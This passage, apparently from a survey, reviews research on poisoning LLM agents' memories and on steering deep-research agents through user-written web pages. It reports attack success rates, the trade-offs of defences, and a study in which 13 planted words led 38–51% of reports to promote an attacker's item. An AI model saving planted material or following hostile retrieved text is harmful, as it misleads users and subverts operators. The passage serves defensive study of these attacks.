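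Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) includes a newer one, GPT-5.6-terra, in tests on MPBench, a collection of memory attacks that Dash, Ge and colleagues compiled in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). In its tests without a defence, 26.7% of attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6-terra and 49.8% on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.6-terra saved 21.9% of the planted material to memory, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o-mini. This fits Dash and colleagues' finding that agents that save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit. MPBench covers six classes of attack, so these percentages aren't comparable with MINJA's.

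The best of five existing defences halved the rate on GPT-5.6-terra, and the other four left it above 21%. MemLineage barely helped, at 24.6%, perhaps because it blocks actions and the test counted answers. *SAFE-Mem*'s method, which decides before the search begins what each record may influence, kept the rate between 6.2% and 7.1% however many records the agent retrieved. No independent group has repeated that result, and *SAFE-Mem* acknowledges a trade-off in retrieval between finding useful records and holding back.

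Defences also act on the harmless conversations that make up nearly all of an agent's work. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on conversations that contained no attack. Together they used 4.5% more tokens and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. One defence used a language model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, but a reviewer who examined 50 of the withheld memories found reason to suspect only two. Accuracy held up anyway, presumably because the agent retrieved ten memories at a time and could often do without one. Retrieving only one or two makes an attack harder, but losing one might then reduce accuracy more.

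### Hostile text outside the agent's own memory

Some agents can pass one person's words to another without a shared memory, because they search the web for each request. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that write long reports from web searches, and found that different questions on one topic often led to the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. The researchers simulated an attacker adding 13 words to one such page by altering the search results rather than the page itself. When the search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned what the attacker was promoting.

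Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. The owner of a shared memory could delete the hostile sentence, but the agent's operator can't, because the sentence is on somebody else's website.
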